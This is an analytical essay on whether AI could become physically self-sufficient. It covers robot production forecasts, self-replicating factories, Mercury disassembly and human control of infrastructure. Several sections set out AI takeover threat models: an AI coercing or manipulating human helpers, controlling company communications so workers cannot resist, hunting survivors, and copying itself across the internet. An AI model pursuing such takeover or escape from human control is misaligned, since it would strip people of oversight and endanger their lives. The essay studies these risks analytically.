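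Whether AI could keep itself running without people depends partly on how much of the economy it would need. In the discussion under *The economy is a graph, not a pipeline* (2026), one participant suggests automating a stripped-down core of the economy that makes machine tools, wire, motors and the other machines the core requires. The participant admits that this core would be very large and hard to separate from everything else, though much smaller than today's economy. It wouldn't need restaurants or hairdressers, but it would still need sources of raw materials, such as a mine in Chile.

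Cotra wants somebody to map which jobs people still do in producing AI, and to count how many of those people the AIs couldn't do without. She guesses that today the number is tens of millions. She and Lee would both also watch how quickly humanoid robots improve and how quickly their numbers grow. Lee cares about humanoids in particular because a simpler machine bolted to the floor usually needs a person beside it. If automation spread rapidly without many humanoids, that would suggest to him that people were still essential.

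He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots. This can be checked against an estimate by Denain and Rivière, who assume that robots become good enough at the end of 2027 for demand to surge, and that people still run the factories. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Current output of precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb, would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. They conclude that the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible.

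If factories made 3 million robots in 2031 and doubled their output every year, the total would pass 100 million in 2036 and a billion in 2039. That is close to Cotra's date, but it requires robots that are good enough by next year, last for years and can do the jobs in the table. Lee's lower limit of 20 years seems too confident, but ten years would be enough only if almost nothing went wrong.

Cotra also thinks a superintelligence might skip humanoid robots and direct laboratory research towards tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that a clever enough AI would probably find a method like this eventually, but thinks it could take decades. The arguments about rounds of experiments apply here, and they don't justify much confidence in either view.

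### Robots that build robots

The forecast for 2039 assumes that output doubles every year for eight years. Industries rarely sustain that growth, but they have never been able to manufacture their own workers. *The Industrial Explosion* (Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes how growth might speed up once industries can do this.

In the first stage Davidson and Hadshar describe, people still do the physical work, but AI tells them how. They estimate that good instructions could double what each worker produces and that better management could triple what firms produce. With other gains, they think physical output could rise about tenfold within a few years. They base the figures partly on how much the best workers and firms outperform the average. This comparison is weak evidence of what would happen if everyone had the same excellent advice, because some of the best firms' advantage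 comes from better equipment or location.

In the second stage, robots replace the human workers and run factories that build more robots and factories. One way to estimate how fast they could multiply is to divide the value a factory adds in a year by the cost of its buildings and equipment. If the two are equal, the factory produces enough in a year to pay for a copy of itself. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that robots and their factories could double about once a year using today's physical technology.

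The third stage relies on microscopic machines that might double in number in days or weeks. Davidson and Hadshar cite fruit flies, two of which can produce about 200 adults in eight days. This shows that matter can copy itself that fast, but fruit flies live on sugar and protein that other organisms have made, and nobody can instruct them to build a factory.

Between the second and third stages, experience should make robots cheaper and quicker to build. Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots will double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubles. If the doubling time starts at a year and halves after every doubling, it falls below a week in just under two years, by which time there are 64 times as many robots. If it halves only after every five doublings, the same fall takes nearly ten years and requires about a billion times as many robots. Starting from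 a million robots, that would be more than 100,000 for every person alive, so some resource would probably run short first.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, reached a similar figure for the second stage by another method. His *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the ore and electricity an aluminium smelter buys. If robots can do all the work and the economy reinvests everything it makes, Binder finds that output could double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of its output and new factories need workers. If the robot economy reinvested only half its output, it would still double every 20 months.

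In a more technical article, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, Binder estimates that doubling could take four to eight months with existing or older methods. Some of the savings are easy to believe, such as not building offices. He also shows why construction time matters more as growth gets faster. Let *a* be the amount of new machinery that each unit of machinery makes in a year, and *L* the number of years before the new machinery starts work. The growth rate *g* then satisfies

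g = a × e^(−gL)

and the doubling time is 0.69 / g. With *a* at 0.69 and no delay, machinery doubles in a year, while a six-month delay makes that about 16 months. Now suppose an AI makes the machinery ten times as productive. Without a delay, the doubling time would fall to about five weeks, but with the same six-month delay it would be nearly four months. An AI would have to shorten the delay itself, and it can't make concrete set instantly.

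Both estimates assume that AI can already do every necessary job, so they describe how fast a self-sufficient economy might grow, not when AI will become self-sufficient. Binder also considers a world in which people still have to do one task in 20. He says production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of workers, because everybody who had lost their job could move to the remaining tasks. The arithmetic is right, but displaced workers would have to be willing and able to do those tasks. An accountant, for example, might have to work at the mine in Chile.

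Growth would also be slow at first. Binder calculates that if suitable AI arrived today, overall production would take several years to double, because the world has few robots and not enough machine tools to build more. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation* rejects the idea of humanoid robots building more humanoids by hand. It calls humanoids "needlessly costly, clumsy, and slow" for advanced manufacturing, citing a single robot hand that costs €110,000. This is a good objection to that idea, and it weakens any forecast that simply counts humanoids. It does little to challenge the growth estimates, since Binder also expects robot arms, self-driving excavators and other specialised machines to do most of the work.

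Energy and materials are a more serious difficulty. Davidson and Hadshar argue that shortages of raw materials have never capped economic growth, because people have always found substitutes or improved their mines. But the world economy has typically taken 20 years or more to double, so people had time to adapt. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* objects that four hours of battery storage isn't nearly enough to make solar power reliable. Binder accepts that cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown several times over, and that replacing fossil fuels with solar, batteries and nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time to closer to two years. Growth would still be more than ten times as fast as we are used to.

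### Keeping people in charge of machines

Lee's answer is to keep AI from getting control of the machines. In his Understanding AI essay, he called this approach physicalism and contrasted it with "singularism", the view that a superintelligent AI could take over if it wanted to, so everything depends on giving it the right goals. A physicalist would put the computers that run power stations and pipelines on separate networks, with human operators on site. Driverless cars might have a manual override, and governments might limit their number if nobody could make them secure. Armed forces would keep people in command of their drones.

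Lee points out that much of this would be worth doing even if no AI ever turned hostile, because criminals and foreign governments attack the same systems. But it might not last under commercial pressure. Binder gives the example of a $30,000 robot that works around the clock, replacing labour that costs $30 an hour. It would save $720 a day and pay for itself in six weeks. If one American state banned such robots, the factories would move to another state, and if the whole country banned them, China could build a much larger industry. If output doubled every year, a country that started two years late would have a quarter of its rival's production.

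Governments do hold back from automation when it brings them little profit. In November 2024 the presidents of the United States and China agreed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. A ban on robot workers would be far harder to maintain because, unlike that agreement, it would cause companies to lose sales.

Physicalism doesn't strictly require human workers, however. A power station with no staff can still have a cheap switch that only a person can operate. But people may hesitate to use it once they rely on the AI, just as they may hesitate to cut the cable to Karnofsky's planet.

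If Lee is right that companies will automate 95 to 99% of a job and hire somebody for the rest, the market will keep people in important positions for a long time, even if no law requires it. Binder's one task in 20 might hardly slow growth, but production would stop if everyone who did that task refused to work. They would have to know that something was wrong and act together, which is difficult when an AI runs the company's communications.

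### Destroying, ruling and replacing

Self-sufficiency matters differently depending on whether an AI uses its power to destroy a great deal, to rule through people who keep working, or to replace people.

An AI may need to control a machine or laboratory for only a few hours to cause destruction, and it could release a dangerous virus without knowing how to make chips. An AI that needs people to run its data centres has a reason not to release such a virus, if it is well informed and cares about continuing to exist. That reason doesn't deter an AI that misjudges the consequences or follows a terrorist's orders, and Lee himself expects terrorists and criminals to have AIs that serve them well.

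He was less worried about attacks on infrastructure. In the Understanding AI essay, he wrote that if AI made attacks like Stuxnet and the Ukrainian blackout 100 times as common and ten times as damaging, they would still be a nuisance, not a threat to human existence. A rough calculation supports this. The 2015 blackout left 225,000 customers without electricity for up to six hours. A thousand times that would be up to about 1.35 billion customer-hours, or a little over eight hours for every electricity customer in the United States. That would be tolerable if spread over years, but it could kill a great many people if it happened all at once, along with damage to equipment that takes a year to replace.

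Killing everyone is much harder. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025), Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, describes his team's attempt to work out how an AI might do it. They concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. An AI would therefore have to keep hunting for isolated communities after society had collapsed, and to do that it would need to keep running without human support. The team deliberately left out disasters short of extinction, so its findings don't show whether an AI could cause one.

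Cotra also says AIs would need to be self-sufficient before killing everyone, but her reason is that they would otherwise destroy themselves too. Vermeer's reason is stronger because it applies even to an AI that doesn't mind dying.

An AI that wanted to rule would need people alive and working. Its dependence on them would protect their lives but not necessarily their freedom. Dictators have depended on workers such as farmers and electricians, who could have brought down the government if they had all stopped work together. Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly take over and keep control while people still did essential physical jobs. Lee agrees that an AI could in theory run a society of people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything, but he hopes nobody would put up with it.

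He also doubts that an AI could get that far. He argued in the Understanding AI essay that it would need co-conspirators who would work for months or years and hide their work from their families, and that people rarely feel such loyalty to something they can't meet. This is a good argument about a secret plot by an AI with no official role, but it is weaker when the AI already manages a company.

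Human rulers could benefit from the same machines. Binder points out that governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which has given citizens some power over them. Governments funded by oil can already ignore their people, and a government with robot factories and robot soldiers could do so more easily. People would lose this bargaining power gradually, well before the last human job disappeared.

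Lee's objection is strongest against the idea that AI could replace people, because only that requires full self-sufficiency. An AI can't get rid of people while it depends on tens of millions of workers. But it could wait, or get people to build what it lacks. Cotra expects that a hostile AI might become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing some people. She told Lee that once the number of indispensable people fell to a few thousand or a few hundred, an AI might need only a small group of coerced or willing helpers.

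Lee is reassured because he thinks this would take decades, giving people time to change course. A reader who replied to one of his later essays on Understanding AI wrote that nobody would be reassured to discover that Russia planned to invade the United States but needed several years to build the weapons. This comparison assumes that people already know about the hostile plan, but most of the steps towards self-sufficient AI would look like ordinary investment in robots, power stations and chip factories.

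## Colonising planets and reshaping the environment

If AI could run an economy without people, it might be able to run one on another planet too. People who predict this have in mind an AI together with rockets, mines and factories. The brain-and-arm objection is right that a program couldn't settle Mars without such machines, but it doesn't show whether anyone could build them or whether an AI could come to control them.

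An AI with no body has already directed a machine on another planet. In December 2025 NASA let one of Anthropic's Claude models plan two drives for Perseverance, its rover on Mars. Engineers checked the plans before sending them, and the rover covered about 450 metres. Perseverance also carried a device that made a total of 122 grams of oxygen from Martian air between 2021 and 2023, but nobody has yet made even a simple part such as a bolt from another planet's soil.

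To start a colony, machines would have to do at least five things:

1. Land on the planet with enough equipment to begin work.
2. Collect energy there, and get through nights that last two weeks on the Moon and about three months on Mercury.
3. Dig up the ground and refine it into metal, glass and other materials.
4. Make every part they need, including motors, solar cells and computer chips.
5. Assemble new machines and repair old ones faster than they wear out.

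Better software would help with all of these, because it could improve the designs and deal with breakdowns. But somebody would still have to build and launch the first machines.

The AI could stay on Earth for some of the work. A radio signal takes 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon and between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars. The nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light years away. A robot there would wait over eight years for a reply from Earth, so the AI would have to travel with it, as a brain does with its arm.

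### A machine in a sea of spare parts

Sending a whole industry through space would be extremely expensive, so the usual proposal is to send one self-replicating machine, which can build a working copy of itself from raw materials, and let it multiply. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of such machines in the 1940s and 1950s. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes his first version, a machine surrounded by a "sea" of spare parts, with its instructions on a tape. The machine picks up a part, checks whether it is the one specified on the tape, and throws it back if it isn't. Once it has found and joined all the parts, it copies the tape into the new machine and switches that machine on.

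Von Neumann's machine follows the tape to build the new machine, and then simply duplicates the tape. This solves the old puzzle of how a machine can copy itself without needing a description of itself that includes a description of the description, and so on forever. Living cells use their DNA in the same two ways.

Von Neumann imagined a general-purpose builder that could use its stock of parts to make whatever a tape described, including another builder. He showed that this works on an imaginary grid of squares, each in one of 29 states. Freitas and Gilbreath mention another common objection, that an assembly line can make cars but no number of cars can make an assembly line. This is true because cars can't make anything, so it doesn't apply to a general-purpose builder.

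So nothing in logic prevents a machine from copying itself. But von Neumann's sea supplies finished parts, and he knew that the problem becomes trivial if the parts are complicated enough. A robot that puts a fuse into an otherwise complete robot has, in a sense, copied itself. In 2005 researchers at MIT built a physical version of the sea of parts. Electronic tiles drifted on a cushion of air and joined together to copy a string of five tiles, but people had made all the tiles.

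### NASA's factory on the Moon

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study team in California tried to design a factory that could copy itself using soil as its raw material. A rocket would land a 100-tonne "seed" on the Moon. Five robots would melt the ground into slabs with focused sunlight and lay a platform 120 metres across. Other robots would dig up soil and carry it to a chemical plant to extract useful materials, which workshops would turn into parts. A roof of solar cells would supply about 1.7 megawatts. After a year of unpacking, the factory would make 100 tonnes of its own components each year, enough for a copy of itself.

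The team chose the 100 tonnes and the one year as trial values. Earlier studies had suggested masses from 15 tonnes, for a factory that copied only part of itself, to 433 tonnes, for one that travelled to another star. A hundred tonnes was within that range, and NASA could plausibly have delivered it. The team's machines added up to between 63 and 146 tonnes, but Freitas and Gilbreath call such figures "only crude estimates".

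The year is also a *working* year, which takes up two calendar years in the team's growth table, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stand idle during the long lunar nights. The number of factories would therefore double every two calendar years.

Even so, copying would save a great deal of time. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes an earlier calculation about making a million tonnes of solar cells on the Moon. A 100-tonne plant that couldn't copy itself would need 6,000 years. If the number of plants instead doubled every year for ten years before any of them made solar cells, the resulting 1,024 plants could finish the job in about six more years.

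The main difficulty is closure, the team's term for the share of its own needs that a factory can supply. Getting 90% of the necessary materials is fairly easy, and takes between 2 and 14 kilograms of lunar soil for each kilogram of product. The last few per cent are much harder, because some elements are very scarce on the Moon. A factory designed to use only 18 elements would need 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product, while one that used the 84 elements that American industry uses would need nearly 3,000. The team therefore suggested that it might be cheaper to settle for 90 to 95% and import the rest from Earth as "vitamins".

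But the imports would have to double along with the factories. If each new factory needs five tonnes from Earth, the tenth doubling adds 512 factories and takes 2,560 tonnes of imports. The twentieth takes 2.6 million tonnes. Whoever supplied the imports could stop the growth by withholding them. Chips would be an obvious import, since they weigh little and are extremely hard to make.

A journal article on the same study, also called *Advanced automation for space missions*, explains that the team assessed what technology such missions would need to become feasible by the end of the century. Robots and software have improved greatly since then, but nobody has built a factory that makes all its own parts, even on Earth, where air, water and human repairs are available. Freitas and Gilbreath observe that an industrial country is already a kind of self-replicating organism made of people and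 machines. It's the only kind of self-replicating industry we have, and it still depends on people.

### Taking Mercury apart

The best-known plan on a larger scale comes from Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013). They argue that an advanced civilisation could easily spread even to other galaxies, which makes it more puzzling that we see no sign of aliens. In their plan, machines take Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. The collectors power the launch of self-replicating probes towards every galaxy within reach.

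The title refers to the six hours of the Sun's output that would be enough to launch all the probes if the part of each probe that copies itself weighs 30 grams. If that part weighs 500 tonnes, the launch could take up to 11,400 years. Armstrong and Sandberg take the 500-tonne figure from a detailed 1980 design. They base the 30-gram figure on living things, pointing out that a small acorn weighs a gram and grows into a tree. They assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything nature does and automate any task that can be done.

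NASA's factory gives a rough idea of how long it would take to use up a planet. Mercury has a mass of 3.3 × 10^23 kilograms, and the seed has a mass of 10^5, so

number of doublings = log₂(3.3 × 10^23 / 10^5) ≈ 62

The table shows how long this would take, along with two earlier milestones: when the factories would produce four billion tonnes a year, roughly what the NASA team thought all human industry produced, and when factories 120 metres across would cover the whole surface of Mercury.

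| Time per doubling | Output matches human industry (25 doublings) | Factories cover Mercury (33 doublings) | Factories weigh as much as Mercury (62 doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25 years | 33 years | 62 years |
| 2 years | 50 years | 66 years | 124 years |
| 5 years | 125 years | 165 years | 310 years |

Once the factories covered the planet, they would still weigh only about two billionths as much as the planet itself. They couldn't keep doubling by spreading over new ground, so most later growth would have to happen in space.

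Armstrong and Sandberg get a much shorter time of 31 years and 85 days, although they assume a five-year delay in turning rock into working collectors. They start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury and assume that a third of the sunlight becomes useful power, a tenth of that power is used to launch material into space, and half of the material becomes collectors. On those figures, one square kilometre of panels could launch enough material in five years for about 670 square kilometres of collectors, so the area would far more than double with each five-year delay. Six such rounds would be more than enough to surround the Sun.

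This works only if energy is the sole limit. The diggers, refineries and launchers would also have to multiply 670-fold in each round to use all the new power. Armstrong and Sandberg think a major government could plausibly set up a small mine on Mercury today, at great expense, though no spacecraft has made a controlled landing there.

The Quantum Milkman objects in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* that heat would be a problem too. Lifting all of Mercury's material into space takes 1.8 × 10^30 joules, and in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan most of the material leaves in the last four years. They allow another nine times that energy for processing and losses. Suppose that only a ninth of this extra energy, or 1.8 × 10^30 joules, ends up as heat on the planet. The surface would have to glow at about 7,600 kelvin, hotter than the surface of the Sun, to get rid of that heat in four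 years.

A surface at temperature T radiates σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is a constant equal to 5.67 × 10^−8. If the machines could work at 1,000 kelvin, or about 730°C, then

time needed = waste heat / (surface area × σT⁴) ≈ 13,000 years

If the machines released only a hundredth as much waste heat on the planet, the time would fall to about 130 years. Engineers could also build huge radiators or do most of the processing in orbit. So heat doesn't make the plan impossible, but it could easily matter more than how fast the factories can copy themselves.

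The general idea still has supporters. Beren (2026), in *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe*, accepts that such probes are feasible and would need little energy, but calls the whole subject extremely speculative.

### How much the brain would weigh

A probe that has to make its own decisions needs a computer, and the computer needs power. Hein and Baxter (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, estimate that a probe carrying an AI with the computing power of a human brain would weigh 260 tonnes if built between 2050 and 2060. That is nearly nine million times as heavy as Armstrong and Sandberg's 30 grams.

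Hein and Baxter assume that the brain performs 10^20 operations per second. They also assume that computers will manage 2.5 × 10^15 per kilogram by then, which is 100,000 times better than the supercomputer they started from. The computer would therefore weigh

10^20 / (2.5 × 10^15) = 40,000 kilograms, or 40 tonnes

It would use about 100 megawatts. The solar cells to supply this would weigh 100 tonnes and the radiators to get rid of the heat another 100, which leaves 20 tonnes for everything else. The estimate doesn't include the fuel and engines the probe would need to reach another star and slow down.

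More than three-quarters of the payload's weight is for powering and cooling the computer, so the total depends mainly on how efficient computers become. A human brain runs on about 25 watts. A computer that efficient would need hardly any solar cells or radiators, and Hein and Baxter calculate that if computers keep improving at the same rate, the whole payload might weigh about a kilogram by 2090.

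Hein and Baxter expect the AI to be switched off between the stars, where it would have no sunlight to run on. They also think such a complicated computer would need constant repair by robots with a store of spare parts. On a long journey, then, the brain and its arms would depend equally on each other. Hein and Baxter leave open how the AI would manage self-replication, which they call a neglected subject for research.

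### Remaking the Earth

Existing kinds of machine can change the Earth's environment. Since the eighteenth century, people using furnaces, engines and ploughs have increased the carbon dioxide in the air by about half and warmed the planet by more than one degree, without planning to. An AI that managed enough companies could do something similar by increasing their production, though it would need a great many people and machines and take decades.

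Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to go much further, and don't think it would have to hate people or care about the landscape to do so. In If Anyone Builds It's *Wouldn’t AI only care about the digital realm?*, they compare it with people who dig giant pit mines because they want things made of metal, not because they have feelings about what lies underground. An AI could likewise want matter and energy to build and cool more computers and launch probes to collect more resources. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) recounts their comparison with orangutans, whose forests people destroy without ill will.

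Heat alone could harm us. According to *Forget woke chatbots*, Yudkowsky said on a *New York Times* podcast that "the humans get cooked in a very literal sense" if fusion power stations and computing centres keep spreading.

The physics is simple enough to check. People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and nearly all of it ends up as heat. The Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight. After six doublings, energy use would be

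20 × 2^6 = 1,280 terawatts, or about 1% of absorbed sunlight

If the world's energy use doubled six more times, it would release 2.5 watts of heat per square metre of the planet's surface, roughly as much as the carbon dioxide that people have added to the air now traps. A simple estimate puts the average surface temperature at the boiling point of water after 13 or 14 doublings from today's level. The last doubling took about 40 years, so six more would take 240 years at that rate, but only six years if a robot economy doubled its energy use every year.

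This calculation applies to nuclear power, fossil fuels and energy beamed down from space. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, because most of the sunlight they collect would have warmed the Earth anyway, but they take up land. If each square metre of panel supplies 40 watts on average, day and night, generating 1,280 terawatts would require 32 million square kilometres of panels, more than the area of Africa.

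An AI would have some reason to keep the Earth from getting too hot, since computers are harder to cool in hot surroundings. That wouldn't necessarily protect us, because computers can work at temperatures that would kill a person and most crops. The AI could also put its hottest machinery in space, but only if launching it took fewer resources than running it in the heat.

### Hours, days and a missed deadline

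Yudkowsky and Soares's book also includes a much faster scenario, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson summarises in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a review on his blog. In it, an AI copies itself across the internet, builds robot factories, and then releases tiny self-replicating machines that consume the surface of the Earth within hours or days. Aaronson writes that a large part of him still thinks there must be practical bottlenecks that the book hasn't fully accounted for, but he came away convinced that governments should be far more cautious about AI.

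Bacteria show why the scenario is hard to dismiss and why his doubt is reasonable. *The Industrial Explosion* notes that small things copy themselves faster than large ones, and a common gut bacterium can divide every 20 minutes. At that rate, one cell could multiply into a trillion tonnes of bacteria, roughly the dry weight of all life on Earth, in about 101 doublings, or less than a day and a half. Bacteria have had billions of years to do this but never have, because they run out of food.

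Tiny machines would need energy as well. A trillion tonnes of dry plant matter contains about 2 × 10^22 joules, roughly the energy the Earth absorbs from sunlight in two days. If machines made of something similar captured a tenth of that sunlight, they would need at least 19 days to grow to the same weight. At 1%, which is about the most that plants typically capture, it would take more than six months. Machines that got their energy by consuming plants and animals could grow faster. Growing that much in "days" would therefore require either machines far better at capturing sunlight than anything alive or machines that eat living things, and nobody knows how to make either. Machines that took a year would still be worrying.

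Yudkowsky's record on this subject is poor. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, points out that Yudkowsky once predicted that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but adds that someone can make a series of overconfident predictions like this and still turn out to be right. The missed date is a good reason to distrust Yudkowsky's dates, but it is little evidence about whether such machines are possible.

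Maciej Cegłowski objected that people were making unwarranted assumptions when they expected any intelligent machine to want to conquer the galaxy. In the same talk as the story of Hawking's cat, he described a brilliant roommate who spent his days playing computer games. MIRI's *The Problem* gives the usual reply, that power and resources help with almost any goal, and that companies are deliberately training AI to pursue long-term goals persistently.

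Cegłowski is right that intelligence doesn't guarantee ambition, but his roommate's goal took only a computer and some free time. An AI with a similarly limited goal might leave the planets alone, but one that wanted as much computing power as possible would have a use for Mercury. Showing that many AIs would be lazy isn't enough, because it would take only one AI with that goal to start colonising planets.

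### Arms that build arms

The comparison with a brain and its arm is right that somebody has to supply the first machine in every one of these plans. An AI that had worked out how to take Mercury apart couldn't start until people, or machines that people had built, put a mine there. Any of the five steps could delay it, and the AI couldn't make up for a missing rocket by improving its plan.

The comparison leaves out the possibility that robots could build more robots. A human arm can't make another arm, so a person's physical strength stays about the same however clever they are. But a factory that could copy itself would turn one arm into two, then four, then eight. The AI's other ways of acting on the world would only have to be good enough to get the first factory working.

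People who waited for a visible change in Mercury would notice this growth very late, because after 52 of the 62 doublings the factories would still weigh only about a thousandth as much as the planet. The share of its own parts that a factory can make is a much better warning sign, and people could measure it while there was still only one factory. A government could stop a factory on the Moon by refusing to launch it, or later by refusing to send it chips. Neither would work against its thousandth copy if the copies could make everything themselves.
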